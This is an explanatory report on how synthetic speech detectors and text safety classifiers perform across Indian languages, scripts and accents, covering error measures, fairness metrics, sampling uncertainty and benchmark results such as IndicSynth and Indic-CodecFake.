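# Language and Accent Gaps in Synthetic Speech Detection and Safety Classifiers

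## Synthetic speech detectors, safety classifiers and the languages of India

A synthetic speech detector, also called an audio deepfake detector or an anti-spoofing detector, scores how likely a recording is to be machine-made. A safety classifier labels text or speech as harmful or harmless. A guard model is a safety classifier that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Developers have trained and tested detectors and classifiers mostly on English and a few other languages with plenty of data, so error rates may differ for other languages. A language gap is the difference in a detector's or classifier's error rates between two languages, accents or ways of writing, under stated conditions.

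A hypothetical Marathi speaker in Pune rings her bank, which runs a detector over the call because a fraudster with a few seconds of her voice could clone it. If the detector flags her own voice as synthetic, she cannot get at her money until she proves her identity some other way. If it passes the clone, the fraudster may get at her money. That evening she asks a health chatbot a question in Marathi, typed in Latin letters: "8 vya mahinyat kay kalji ghyavi" (what care should one take in the eighth month). A guard model screening the message could block this harmless question about pregnancy as sexual content. It could also let through a threat that somebody else typed in the same informal spelling. The question comes from *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which gives it in the original Devanagari script as an example from messages to an Indian maternal health service.

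A bank clerk listening for fakes would be a weak substitute for the detector. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes an experiment with English and Mandarin clips in which listeners caught about 73% of the fakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.

### How synthetic speech is made

The front end of a text-to-speech system converts written text into phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. An acoustic model uses the phonemes to predict a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the voice has in each frequency band over time, and a vocoder converts the spectrogram into a waveform. Some newer systems merge these stages. To clone a particular person's voice, the system also needs a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that a separate network computes from a sample of that voice. The acoustic model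 uses the embedding to make its output resemble the person's voice.

Voice conversion starts from speech. One component extracts what the source speaker said and another extracts the pitch. A conversion model combines both with the target's speaker embedding, and a vocoder produces the new waveform. This poses a different threat to the bank than text-to-speech does, because the fraudster can be a Marathi speaker who talks to the clerk live, with human timing and pronunciation, while the software changes the timbre. Sun and colleagues note that conversion systems carry over the target's timbre and average intonation but do not reliably capture the accent.

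Neural audio codecs are networks that compress sound. An encoder E maps a waveform x to a short sequence of discrete codes, z = E(x), and a decoder D rebuilds an approximation of the waveform, D(z). In recent speech generators, a language model predicts the codes one after another, much as a chatbot predicts words. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes how the codec's decoder then reconstructs the speech.

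Researchers who want many codec-made clips often skip the language model and pass real recordings through a codec. In *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM*, Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) did this with recordings in 12 Indian languages, using a range of codecs, and labelled the output as fake. Each synthetic clip therefore has the same speaker, words and recording conditions as a bona fide clip (the recording of a real person). But a phone or messaging service could use the same kind of codec just to save bandwidth, and the organisers of ASVspoof 5, the latest edition of the main public challenge for detectors, ran bona fide speech through a neural codec and still labelled it bona fide. The same operation on the same voice can thus get opposite labels in two datasets, and a detector that has learned one convention will make errors under the other, in any language.

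### From waveform to flag

The detector's input is the waveform, a long list of air-pressure measurements. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) provides two baseline detectors that each take four seconds of audio, or 64,000 measurements at 16,000 samples a second. Telephone speech is often sampled at half that rate, so the challenge includes clips that the organisers reduced to 8,000 samples a second, compressed, and brought back up to 16,000. This processing can erase some of the traces a speech generator leaves.

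The detector then condenses the waveform into features. Early detectors summarised the spectrum with hand-designed formulas. Later ones applied image-style neural networks to the spectrogram or learned their own filters directly from the waveform. Many current detectors take their features from a self-supervised speech model such as XLS-R or WavLM. These models are pretrained to predict properties of hidden stretches of speech, which requires no transcripts or labels of real and fake. Their internal activations are useful for many tasks, including detection.

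A classifier then reduces the features to one number, the score. Rai, Kumar J and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection*, built a detector about as simple as the design allows. They used the encoder of Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, with its weights unchanged. Whisper learned from transcribed speech, so it is not self-supervised, but it does the same job here as a self-supervised encoder. They averaged its output over the length of the clip to get 768 numbers. They then trained a small network on examples of real and synthetic speech to reduce those to 192 numbers, then to 64, then to a single value.

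In the last step, the bank flags the call if its score is above a threshold, which the bank can change without retraining any model. A lower threshold catches more clones but also flags more genuine customers. In many deployments, a second model, for speaker verification, checks whether the voice belongs to the account holder, so an attacker with a good clone is trying to pass both checks.

A detector's score can depend on cues in the signal, such as the faint, regular marks a vocoder leaves on everything it produces, or on phonetic cues, such as how long sounds last, how one runs into the next and how the pitch moves. The difference matters here because phonetic cues vary with language, dialect and speaker, according to Sun and colleagues, who also describe them as harder to imitate and easier to explain. One such feature, which they say generators seldom model explicitly, is breathy voice.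 Breathiness is mostly a matter of style in English, but in Marathi it distinguishes words, in consonants such as *bh* and *gh*. A detector that learned what normal breathiness sounds like from English could misjudge real Marathi for that reason alone. No experiment cited here isolates this effect, so it remains a hypothesis.

### Screening text and speech for harm

A text safety classifier has the same basic structure. A tokenizer splits the message into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The model turns the tokens into vectors and combines them layer by layer, and a final layer produces a score for harm, often one for each category such as hate, violence or self-harm. Some guard models are adapted chat models. The developer gives them a written policy along with the message, and the probability of the answer "unsafe" serves as the score. The system again blocks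 whatever scores above a threshold.

Failures can begin with the tokenizer. One fitted to a particular way of writing a language splits other ways into smaller, less informative pieces. For one Indian model, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 1.94 tokens per Marathi word in Devanagari and 3.77 for the same words in Latin letters. Later steps depend on whether the training data contained the relevant words. In *Challenges and Considerations with Code-Mixed NLP for Multilingual Societies*, Srivastava and Singh (2021) give an example of hate speech in mixed Hindi and English that begins "Look ye politicians suvar jaise baithe rahte hain", meaning that these politicians sit around like pigs. A classifier trained only on English would have no evidence of the insult, because the English words are harmless and the insult is *suvar*, a Hindi word in Latin letters.

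The example also shows how much a classifier's score depends on the annotators' labels. Srivastava and Singh define hate speech as disparagement on the basis of a characteristic such as race, gender or religion, and being a politician does not seem to fit that definition. Another team of annotators might mark the sentence as merely rude. A classifier trained on the first team's labels would then be marked wrong on the second team's test, even if language had no effect on its performance.

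Safety classifiers can handle speech in two ways. The first is to transcribe the recording with a speech recogniser and score the transcript with a text classifier. This method can reuse existing text classifiers, but it loses tone of voice and adds the recogniser's errors to the classifier's own. The recogniser may, for example, mishear the word that conveyed a threat. The second is to classify the audio directly. An encoder computes features, as in a synthetic speech detector, and a classifier trained on harmful and harmless recordings uses them to produce the score. This method preserves tone, but someone must first collect and label harmful speech in the target language.

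### The error measures

Throughout, "positive" means synthetic for a detector and harmful for a safety classifier. A true positive (TP) is a synthetic clip or harmful message that the system flags, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a bona fide clip or harmless message that the system flags, and a true negative (TN) is one that it does not flag.

| Measure | Formula | For the bank's calls |
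|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of real voices that the detector flags |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | Share of synthetic voices that it misses |
| Equal error rate (EER) | Value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal | One figure for how well the scores separate real from synthetic |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged calls that really are synthetic |
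| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of synthetic calls that it flags, or 1 minus the false negative rate |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, low if either is low |

Precision and F1 depend on the share of calls that are synthetic as well as on the detector, so either figure alone can mislead. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 calls, of which 5% are synthetic, the share that Wang and colleagues assume in their main cost measure. If the detector has an EER of 5% and the bank sets the threshold at the point where the two error rates are equal, the detector flags 475 of the 500 synthetic calls and 475 of the 9,500 real ones. Recall is then 95%, F1 is about 0.66 and precision is 50%, meaning that half of the flagged calls come from genuine customers. If only 1% of calls were synthetic, precision would fall to about 16% with the same error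 rates.

Detection papers differ in which class they treat as positive. In ASVspoof 5, a "miss" is a bona fide clip that the detector rejects, and a "false alarm" is a synthetic clip that it accepts. In this report, these are a false positive and a false negative, respectively.

### Languages, scripts and ways of mixing them

The latest official figures on India's languages date from 2011, and the next population count is due in February 2027, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. *Language, India, States and Union Territories* (Office of the Registrar General, India, 2018) lists 121 languages. The Eighth Schedule of the Constitution names 22 of them, known as scheduled languages, which are the mother tongues of 96.7% of the population. Marathi, with 83 million speakers, ranks third after Hindi and Bengali.

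Almost everyone in India speaks a language from one of four families. Indo-Aryan languages, a branch of Indo-European that includes Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, account for 78% of speakers. Dravidian languages, such as Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, account for just under 20%. Austro-Asiatic languages, such as Santali, and Tibeto-Burman languages, such as Manipuri, account for about 1% each, though 66 of the 121 languages are Tibeto-Burman. A safeguard's performance in Hindi is therefore weak evidence of how well it works in Santali or Manipuri.

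Scripts do not follow these language families. Hindi, Marathi and Nepali share Devanagari; Bengali and Assamese share another script; Tamil, Telugu, Gujarati and others each have their own; and Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script. On phones, many people instead type their language in Latin letters, as the woman in Pune did. This is called romanised text. Khullar and colleagues found that 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu messages in their maternal health data were romanised. The data came from one WhatsApp service used mainly by mothers, pregnant women and carers, and other groups may differ. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a 2014 analysis of social media in which 93% of posts by native Hindi speakers were in Roman script. There is no comparable rate for Marathi. Khullar and colleagues tested 253 Marathi messages in Devanagari and 165 in Latin letters,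 but they drew that sample to cover all their languages, so the ratio does not show how often people use each script.

Romanised text has no standard spelling. People spell by ear, so *kalji* (care) in the question about the eighth month could just as easily be *kaalji* or *kalaji*. Writing a language in Roman letters also does not make it English. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) gives the example of the Hindi greeting "aap kaise hain" (how are you?), which keeps its Hindi vocabulary, grammar and degree of politeness.

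Code-mixed speech or text, by contrast, uses two or more languages within one utterance or message. Srivastava and Singh give "hamaare paas poori tarah se svaayatt vaahan hai" as the romanised Hindi for "We have a fully autonomous vehicle" and "Hamare paas fully autonomous vaahan hai" as the Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English. The first version is romanised but not mixed, and a writer can also mix the languages without romanising by putting the English words into Devanagari. The *Language Atlas of India, 2011* reports that more than 26% of people are bilingual, so the opportunity for mixing is large.

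Accent is also distinct from dialect. An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, while a dialect has its own vocabulary and grammar as well. Both can affect a synthetic speech detector, but accent disappears in writing, so only dialect can affect a text classifier.

The line between a dialect and a language is partly an administrative decision. Census workers in 2011 were told to write down whatever name people gave for their mother tongue, without judging whether it was a dialect. They recorded 19,569 names, which the Office of the Registrar General, India then sorted and grouped. Its total of 528 million for Hindi includes 322 million people who answered Hindi, 51 million who answered Bhojpuri and 26 million who answered Rajasthani. Maithili was counted as Hindi up to 1991 and has been a separate scheduled language since the 2001 census. Many people in Maharashtra regard Ahirani as a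 dialect of Marathi, but the census groups it under a separate language, Khandeshi. A test set labelled "Hindi" or "Marathi" may therefore cover a wide or a very narrow range of speech.

### Why English and Chinese training data might leave a gap

Shared testing of synthetic speech detectors grew out of ASVspoof (automatic speaker verification spoofing), a series of public challenges that began in 2015. Each edition supplied a common set of real and synthetic clips and scoring rules, which made detectors comparable for the first time. Sun and colleagues list English as the language of every edition. The first had 106 speakers. The newest had more than 4,000, a far more varied group recorded on many kinds of device, but Wang and colleagues took them all from the English part of a multilingual collection. When early work covered another language, it was usually Chinese. The 2022 ADD challenge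 added Mandarin, and Girish and colleagues found that existing datasets of codec-made speech were almost entirely in English or Chinese.

A detector trained on such data learns to recognise bona fide speech from English or Chinese speakers. The sounds and rhythms of real Marathi may differ enough that the detector labels it synthetic, which would raise the false positive rate. The detector learns to recognise synthetic speech from the generators in its training set. A fraudster who wants Marathi may need a different generator, with traces that were absent from the training data, and that would raise the false negative rate.

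The gap may be smaller for three reasons. If a detector relies mainly on artifacts from a vocoder or codec, the language of the clip should matter less, because the same component leaves similar artifacts in any speech. A self-supervised model like XLS-R is pretrained on many languages, even if the classifier on top of it is not trained on them. A generator with little Marathi training data may also produce less natural Marathi speech, which would be easier to detect.

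## Choosing the measure of a gap

Most papers on synthetic speech detectors report an equal error rate (EER), but a detector can have the same EER for Marathi and English and still lock out far more Marathi speakers than English speakers. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal, which the tester finds afterwards from labelled clips. With a limited number of clips the two rates may never be exactly equal, so *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) takes the threshold where they are closest and averages them. A tester who does this separately for each language gives each language its own threshold, but the bank in Pune probably has one threshold for all its callers, and had to choose it before they called.

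### One threshold, three languages

Suppose a detector gives higher scores to clips that are more likely to be synthetic, and its scores for bona fide and synthetic speech are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In language A, bona fide speech scores 0 on average and synthetic speech scores 4. The averages are 1 and 5 in language B, and -1 and 3 in language C. In each language, the point halfway between the averages is two standard deviations from both, so the EER is 2.3%. The threshold that produces it is 2 in A, 3 in B and 1 in C.

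The bank tested its detector on A and set the threshold at 2. The table gives the results for 100,000 calls in each language, of which 10 are synthetic.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EER | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| False positive rate at threshold 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| False negative rate at threshold 2 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 15.9% |
| Real calls flagged | 2,275 | 15,864 | 135 |
| Synthetic calls flagged, on average | 9.8 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
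| Precision | 0.43% | 0.06% | 5.9% |

Staff who check the flagged calls would find one clone per 1,600 or so calls in B and one per 17 in C. Precision is highest in C, even though the detector misses the most clones there, so a bank that looked only at precision would mistake C for its best-protected language.

Each score in B is the score in A plus 1. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, prove that applying any strictly increasing function g to the scores, such as adding 1, leaves the EER unchanged. A score s is above a threshold t exactly when g(s) is above g(t), so the detector can still flag every set of clips it could flag before, using g(t) as the threshold instead of t. The available pairs of error rates are therefore the same.

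The proof also covers the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic clip scores higher than a randomly chosen bona fide one. The AUC is 0.998 in all three languages. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) adds the false positive rate at the threshold that lets through 1% of synthetic clips. That rate is 4.7% in A, B and C if the tester sets the threshold separately for each language, so it also hides the gap, even though the measure looks closer to what a bank needs.

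Pooling equal numbers of clips from A, B and C before computing the EER gives 6.1%, compared with 2.3% for each language alone. The increase shows that the languages reach their EERs at different thresholds, but not which language is worse affected or by which type of error.

*VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026) reports a real case in which a detector trained on more data had a pooled EER of 4.04% over 16 test sets, while the separate EERs averaged 1.65%. At the pooled threshold, it flagged 92.9% of the bona fide Russian recordings as fake, along with 32.2% of the Spanish and 15.4% of the Arabic, although its EER within each language was at most 1.95%. A version trained on less data wrongly flagged no more than 3.1% in any language, so the extra training data had shifted the scores. The Russian and Spanish speech came from audiobooks, so recording style may matter here as much as language. The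 section on accents describes another measured threshold shift, for South Asian accents in English.

The shift can be large even without a change of language. Zhou and Wang tested a detector on In-the-Wild, a collection of English recordings of public figures. The detector had an EER of 0.21% on the English benchmark ASVspoof 2019. At the threshold from that benchmark, it rejected 78.7% of the bona fide clips in In-the-Wild and missed 0.3% of the synthetic ones. Its EER of 11.2% on the same recordings suggests a weakened but usable detector, and the average of the two error rates, 39.5%, would not show the bank that nearly all the errors fall on real customers.

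### An EER above 50%

A detector that guesses at random has an EER of 50%. A detector with an EER above 50% tends to score bona fide speech as more synthetic than synthetic speech. If bona fide speech averaged 4 and synthetic speech 0, the reverse of language A, the EER would be 97.7%. The detector would separate the two classes almost perfectly but label nearly every clip wrongly.

*Too Emotional to Be Fake?* (Chen and Koppisetti, 2026) reports several such results. On speech from podcasts, AASIST, a widely used detector, had an EER of 86.3% and an AUC of 0.07, meaning that the synthetic clip got the higher score in only 7% of pairs. Reversing the scores would lower the EER to 13.7%. But on acted speech from another collection, the same detector had an EER of 39.4%, which reversing the scores would make worse. The bank would therefore have to know in advance which kind of speech a call contained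 to decide whether to reverse its score.

Before attributing an EER like this to the language, a tester should check the test. Someone may have read the scores backwards, since Zhou and Wang's scores are higher for bona fide speech and Chen and Koppisetti's are higher for synthetic speech. The two classes may also differ in some way unrelated to being real or fake. In the podcast test, each bona fide clip was two passages spliced together, while the generator made each synthetic clip in one piece. Three of the seven detectors gave higher synthetic scores to the stretches of bona fide audio containing the splice.

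### Fairness measures at a common threshold

Fairness research offers several ways to compare groups once the threshold is fixed. *What You Train Is What You Get* (Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues, 2026) applies six of them to women's and men's voices. These measures work equally well for languages. The last two columns of the table show their values for the constructed example at threshold 2, in percentage points except in the last row.

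| Measure | What it compares | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | Share of all calls flagged | 13.6 | 2.1 |
| Equal opportunity difference | Share of synthetic calls flagged | 2.1 | 13.6 |
| False positive rate gap | Share of real calls flagged | 13.6 | 2.1 |
| Equalised odds difference | Sum of the two gaps above | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Predictive parity difference | Precision | 0.4 | 5.4 |
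| Treatment equality difference | False positives per false negative | 10,000 against 1.2 million | 10,000 against 85 |

Equalised odds gives B and C the same figure, even though B harms genuine callers whom the bank turns away and C harms the victims of clones that get through. Precision and F1 also depend on the share of calls that are synthetic, so they can differ between two languages even if the detector works identically in both. The ratio in the last row becomes unstable when there are few misses, and Fursule and colleagues set aside some of their values for that reason. They also found that the choice of measure changed whether an attack looked unfair for 5 of the 32 attacks they tested.

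A finding in *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila, 2026) prompted this work. The team tested five detectors on ASVspoof 5, using one threshold per detector for both sexes, and found differences in errors that an overall EER does not show. AASIST, for example, had a false positive rate of 35.8% for men and 27.9% for women. The direction of that gap is doubtful. By the paper's figures, AASIST flagged a smaller share of synthetic clips (17% to 20%) than of bona fide ones, and a follow-up by the same team reports a gap of the same size with women worse off.

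In that follow-up, *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection*, Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026) gave women and men separate thresholds, a remedy that the section on reducing the gap discusses for languages. AASIST's false positive rate gap fell from 7.8 to 3.6 points, while its EERs stayed at 24.9% for women and 21.4% for men. *What You Train Is What You Get* compares six ways of setting thresholds. The average EER gap was 1.317 points under all six, while the false positive rate gap ranged from 0.01 to 4.8 points. Fursule and colleagues conclude that thresholds cannot repair the underlying disparity. But the EER gap could not have changed in this comparison, because a group's EER does not depend on the threshold the tester sets.

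The EER is still useful for diagnosis. If two languages have similar EERs but different error rates at the bank's threshold, the scores have shifted, and a different threshold could help. If the EERs differ, the detector is worse at separating real from synthetic speech in one of the languages, and changing the threshold won't fix that.

### Averages, ranges and the worst language

A bank that serves speakers of 22 scheduled languages will want a summary of the rates across languages. The unweighted average false positive rate across A, B and C is 6.1%, which is not close to the rate in any of them. Weighting by calls can almost hide the rate in B. If 90% of calls are in A and 5% in each of the others, the weighted average is 2.8%.

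An average can hide large differences between languages. In *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) set one threshold for each of 11 detectors on existing benchmarks, then ran the detectors on synthetic speech in 66 languages. One detector, Nes2Net, flagged 31% of all clips, and its average rate across languages was 34%. But it flagged 0.01% of the clips in Catalan and 99.8% in Chechen. The speech generators also varied by language, so language alone may not explain the differences.

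The test had no bona fide speech, so it could not measure false positives, and a detector that flagged every clip would have scored 100%. AASIST3 had the highest average, flagging 90% of synthetic clips, but its EER was 41% on the benchmarks used to set its threshold, so it also flagged about 41% of the bona fide speech there.

The worst-group error is the error rate in the language where the detector does worst, here 15.9% in B. It does not show whether B is an exception or one of ten languages with similar rates. The worst language also depends on the type of error, since C is worst for missed clones. The range, 15.7 points here, measures how much error rates differ between languages but not how good the detector is. A detector with false positive rates between 30% and 31% has a smaller range than one with rates between 1% and 5%, but its false positive rate is higher in every language.

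Chance also inflates the worst-group error and the range. If the true error rate were 5% in all 22 languages and the tester had 200 clips in each, the measured rates would typically run from about 2% to 8%.

Averaging within a language can also hide a speech generator that the detector misses, and a fraudster needs only one. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) pairs each bona fide collection with more than 160 speech generators and computes a separate EER for each pair.

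### How many clips, and how many speakers

For an error rate p measured on n independent clips, the 95% interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A 5% error rate is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way on 200 clips, and by about 0.7 on 4,000. For the false positive rate, n is the number of bona fide (real) clips, and for the false negative rate it is the number of synthetic clips. A test set with thousands of synthetic clips and 200 real ones therefore gives a poor estimate of how often real people will be flagged. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a developer's paper on its own detector, reports an EER of 0.556% with an interval of 0.523% to 0.588% on 346,307 English and Chinese clips. It gives no figure for Icelandic because the test set had too few real recordings.

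The formula fails when errors are rare. If a detector makes no errors on 200 clips, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which would mean 1,500 false alarms in 100,000 real calls.

A gap between two languages is more uncertain than the rate for either language. Suppose the false positive rate is 5% in English and 8% in Marathi. With 200 bona fide clips in each, the gap is 3 points give or take 4.8, so there may be no gap. With 4,000 in each, the margin shrinks to 1.1 points. Comparing 21 languages with Hindi at the usual 5% significance level should also produce about one false finding, unless the analysis corrects for the number of comparisons.

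All these intervals are too narrow when clips share speakers. If the detector misjudges one of a woman's clips because of her voice, it will probably misjudge most of the others, so each extra clip of her adds little information. With n clips in total, m per speaker, and a correlation r between the errors on one speaker's clips, the effective number of clips is n / (1 + (m − 1)r). For example, with 4,000 clips from 40 speakers and an illustrative correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 367, and the uncertainty grows from 0.7 points to 2.2. Recording more people therefore reduces the uncertainty more than recording the same people for longer.

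Where they know who is speaking, Chen and Koppisetti allow for this by drawing speakers at random with replacement, keeping all of each speaker's clips together, and repeating the calculation 1,000 times. *What You Train Is What You Get* instead treats its error counts as independent when it tests whether gaps are significant. There were no speaker labels to check that assumption, so some gaps may look more certain than they are.

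### What to report for each language

Zhou and Wang recommend publishing the EER together with both error rates at a threshold fixed in advance. The table lists what else a reader needs to judge a gap between languages, using language B as an example. For a text safety classifier, messages replace clips and writers replace speakers.

| Figure | Detail to give | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Test material | Dialect or accent, generators, and separate counts of bona fide clips, synthetic clips and speakers | None, as the scores are constructed |
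| Threshold | Value, and the data used to set it | 2, set on language A |
| False positive rate | Rate at that threshold, number of errors, and a 95% interval that allows for shared speakers | 15.9% |
| False negative rate | The same, overall and for each generator | 0.1% |
| EER | Rate, and the threshold where it occurs in this language | 2.3%, at threshold 3 |
| Gap from the reference language | Difference in each error rate, with its interval | 13.6 points more false positives and 2.1 points fewer false negatives than A |
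| Expected workload | False alarms per 100,000 calls and precision, for a stated share of synthetic calls | 15,864 false alarms and 0.06% precision, with 10 synthetic calls |

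## Benchmark results for speech in Indian languages

The bank in Pune needs a false positive rate at a fixed threshold to find out how many Marathi speakers its detector would lock out. The main benchmarks for Indian languages instead report equal error rates (EERs), sometimes with accuracy. Detectors trained on English often do very badly on these benchmarks, but language may not be the main cause, because the English and Indian-language tests usually also differ in speech generators and recording conditions.

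IndicSynth, Indic-CodecFake and SEA-CodecFake also all take their real Hindi and Tamil speech from IndicSUPERB, a public collection of transcribed recordings in 12 Indian languages. A feature of those recordings that misleads detectors, such as background noise, could raise error rates on all three benchmarks. Similar results across the three are therefore weaker evidence than similar results from independent tests.

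### Cloned voices in 12 languages

For *IndicSynth*, Sharma, Ekbote and Gupta (2025) made about 4,000 hours of synthetic speech from the voices of 989 IndicSUPERB speakers. They used two generators in every language: XTTS-v2, a text-to-speech system that clones a voice from a sample, and FreeVC24, a voice conversion system. For Bengali they added a third, VITS. They then tested three public detectors, AASIST, its variant AASIST-L and RawNet2, all trained on the English clips of ASVspoof 2019. The test was zero-shot, meaning the detectors had no training on the new languages. Each combination of language and generator had 8,000 bona fide and 8,000 synthetic clips, split equally between women and men.

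AASIST has an EER of 0.83% on ASVspoof 2019, and AASIST-L has one of 0.99%. On the Indian test sets, AASIST's EER ranged from 33% to 93%, AASIST-L's from 39% to 89%, and RawNet2's from 8% to 58%. RawNet2's decline looks smaller because the English EER that Sharma and colleagues give for it, 22.4%, comes from a later and harder challenge. The table gives the EERs of two of the detectors, in percent.

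| Language | AASIST, XTTS-v2 | AASIST, FreeVC24 | RawNet2, XTTS-v2 | RawNet2, FreeVC24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 42.0 | 81.8 | 14.5 | 48.5 |
| Sanskrit | 33.4 | 84.2 | 8.0 | 58.4 |
| Bengali | 70.1 | 88.0 | 56.7 | 53.5 |
| Gujarati | 65.1 | 86.2 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| Kannada | 55.6 | 73.3 | 42.4 | 50.9 |
| Malayalam | 67.6 | 85.8 | 46.9 | 55.7 |
| Marathi | 56.7 | 79.5 | 48.0 | 52.5 |
| Odia | 57.5 | 78.9 | 48.5 | 44.4 |
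| Punjabi | 57.6 | 81.9 | 47.2 | 53.8 |
| Tamil | 61.7 | 81.7 | 51.7 | 55.0 |
| Telugu | 54.3 | 75.7 | 46.3 | 52.8 |
| Urdu | 62.8 | 78.1 | 49.3 | 50.4 |

Across all three detectors, 58 of the 75 EERs are above 50%. On FreeVC24 clips, AASIST's EER is far above 50% in every language, so it tends to score converted voices as more real than recordings of real people. Reversing its scores for Marathi would lower the EER from 79.5% to 20.5%. RawNet2's EERs on the same clips are between 44% and 58%, so its scores barely distinguish real speech from converted speech.

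Recording quality could explain the reversal. If a generator removes noise from a voice, a detector whose training examples of real speech were clean English recordings may mistake the cleaner synthetic clip for the real one. Sharma and colleagues did not test this. The next section covers experiments that separate recording conditions from language.

AASIST's results depend more on the generator than on the language. Among the FreeVC24 clips, the EERs for the best and worst languages are 15 points apart, while switching from XTTS-v2 to FreeVC24 within one language raises the EER by 15 to 51 points. The results also show no clear pattern by language family. AASIST's EER on FreeVC24 clips averages 79% for the four Dravidian languages and 82% for the eight Indo-Aryan ones.

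Small differences between languages in the table may also be due to chance, because some test sets have few speakers. The Odia clips imitate only 26 people, four of them men, so there are about 1,000 clips per man among the 4,000 synthetic male clips. If errors on the same speaker's clips have a correlation of 0.1, the illustrative value used earlier, those 4,000 clips provide about as much information as 40 independent ones.

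Sharma and colleagues also tested speaker verification, which many banks would use as a second check. They ran three models on the clips that most closely imitate their targets, in nine languages. Such models typically have an EER below 10% when telling different people apart in an unfamiliar language. When they had to tell a person from a clone, the EERs ranged from 21% to 44%. The best result for Marathi was 21.6%, so speaker verification would be an unreliable way to catch a clone that the detector had missed.

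### Why Hindi and Sanskrit were easier

RawNet2's EER on the XTTS-v2 clips was 14.5% in Hindi and 8.0% in Sanskrit, but between 42% and 57% in the other ten languages. AASIST and AASIST-L also had their two lowest EERs in these two languages. These results do not necessarily mean that English-trained detectors work better for Hindi than for Marathi.

The way Sharma and colleagues made the clips suggests another explanation, though this is an inference from their tables, not their finding. They used XTTS-v2 without fine-tuning for Hindi and Sanskrit, but for the other ten languages they fine-tuned it on IndicSUPERB, the same collection that supplied the bona fide clips. This would have trained the generator on the voices and probably the recording conditions of the real speech.

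If fine-tuning made no difference and the order of the 12 languages were random, the two languages without fine-tuning would have a 1 in 66 chance of having the two lowest EERs. The other two detectors' results agree but add little evidence, because those detectors scored clips from the same collection.

The FreeVC24 results help rule out the languages themselves as the explanation. On FreeVC24 clips, RawNet2's EER was 48.5% for Hindi and 58.4% for Sanskrit, the highest of the 12 languages. RawNet2's advantage in Hindi and Sanskrit therefore depended on the XTTS-v2 clips. Poor pronunciation is also unlikely to explain the Sanskrit result, since a language identification model seldom recognised the Sanskrit clips from either generator. FreeVC24 was not fine-tuned on IndicSUPERB in any language, but it starts from a real IndicSUPERB recording, which may bring its output close to the real speech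 in another way.

A direct test would compare XTTS-v2 with and without fine-tuning in the same language. Until someone does that, the 14.5% for Hindi is better evidence about one way of making clips than about how well RawNet2 protects Hindi speakers. It also suggests that a fraudster who fine-tunes a generator on local recordings could be much harder to catch.

### Training in one language and testing in another

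Indic-CodecFake, the dataset of real recordings passed through neural codecs, lets researchers change the training language while keeping other conditions fixed. Girish and colleagues applied 14 codec configurations to recordings in the 12 IndicSUPERB languages. They used ten configurations for both training and testing and reserved the other four to test detectors on unfamiliar codecs. The English comparison is CodecFake, an earlier dataset of the same type. The table gives EERs for AASIST and for SATYAM, a detector that Girish and colleagues designed.

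| Training speech | Test speech | AASIST | SATYAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 10.1% | 1.9% |
| English | 12 Indian languages | 40.3% | 7.4% |
| 12 Indian languages | 12 Indian languages | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| 12 Indian languages | English | 29.8% | 3.8% |
| Six Indian languages | The remaining Indian languages | 26.7% and 31.1% | 6.3% and 7.1% |
| Dravidian | Indo-Aryan | 38.7% | 7.8% |
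| Indo-Aryan | Dravidian | 33.5% | 8.5% |

Girish and colleagues treat the rise in EER from 10.1% to 40.3% as evidence that detectors trained on English generalise poorly to Indian speech. But AASIST also does badly on English when trained on Indian speech, with an EER of 29.8%, about 20 points worse than with English training. On Indian speech, training on English instead of Indian data raises its EER by about 28 points. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that AASIST depends on its training data, whichever language that is. Since AASIST reaches 12.5% on Indian speech after training on it, against 10.1% for English, there is little sign that codec-made speech in Indian languages is inherently much harder to detect.

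The English-trained AASIST labelled 48% of the Indian clips correctly. The description of the dataset implies that the test set contains all ten codec versions of each real clip. If so, ten elevenths of the clips are synthetic, and AASIST must have missed between 47% and 57% of them, however well it did on the real ones. Its false positive rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. After training on Indian speech, AASIST's accuracy was 90.6%, but accuracy is a poor guide on such a test set, because a detector that flagged every clip would score 90.9%.

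The last three rows of the table are better evidence of a language effect, because all the real speech comes from IndicSUPERB and the codecs stay the same. AASIST's EER rose by 14 to 19 points on languages missing from its training data, and by 21 to 26 points if the whole language family was missing. Detectors for Marathi may therefore benefit more from other Indo-Aryan speech than from Tamil or Telugu. The four unfamiliar codecs raised AASIST's EER by only 2 points, to 14.4%, or to 16.3% with background noise.

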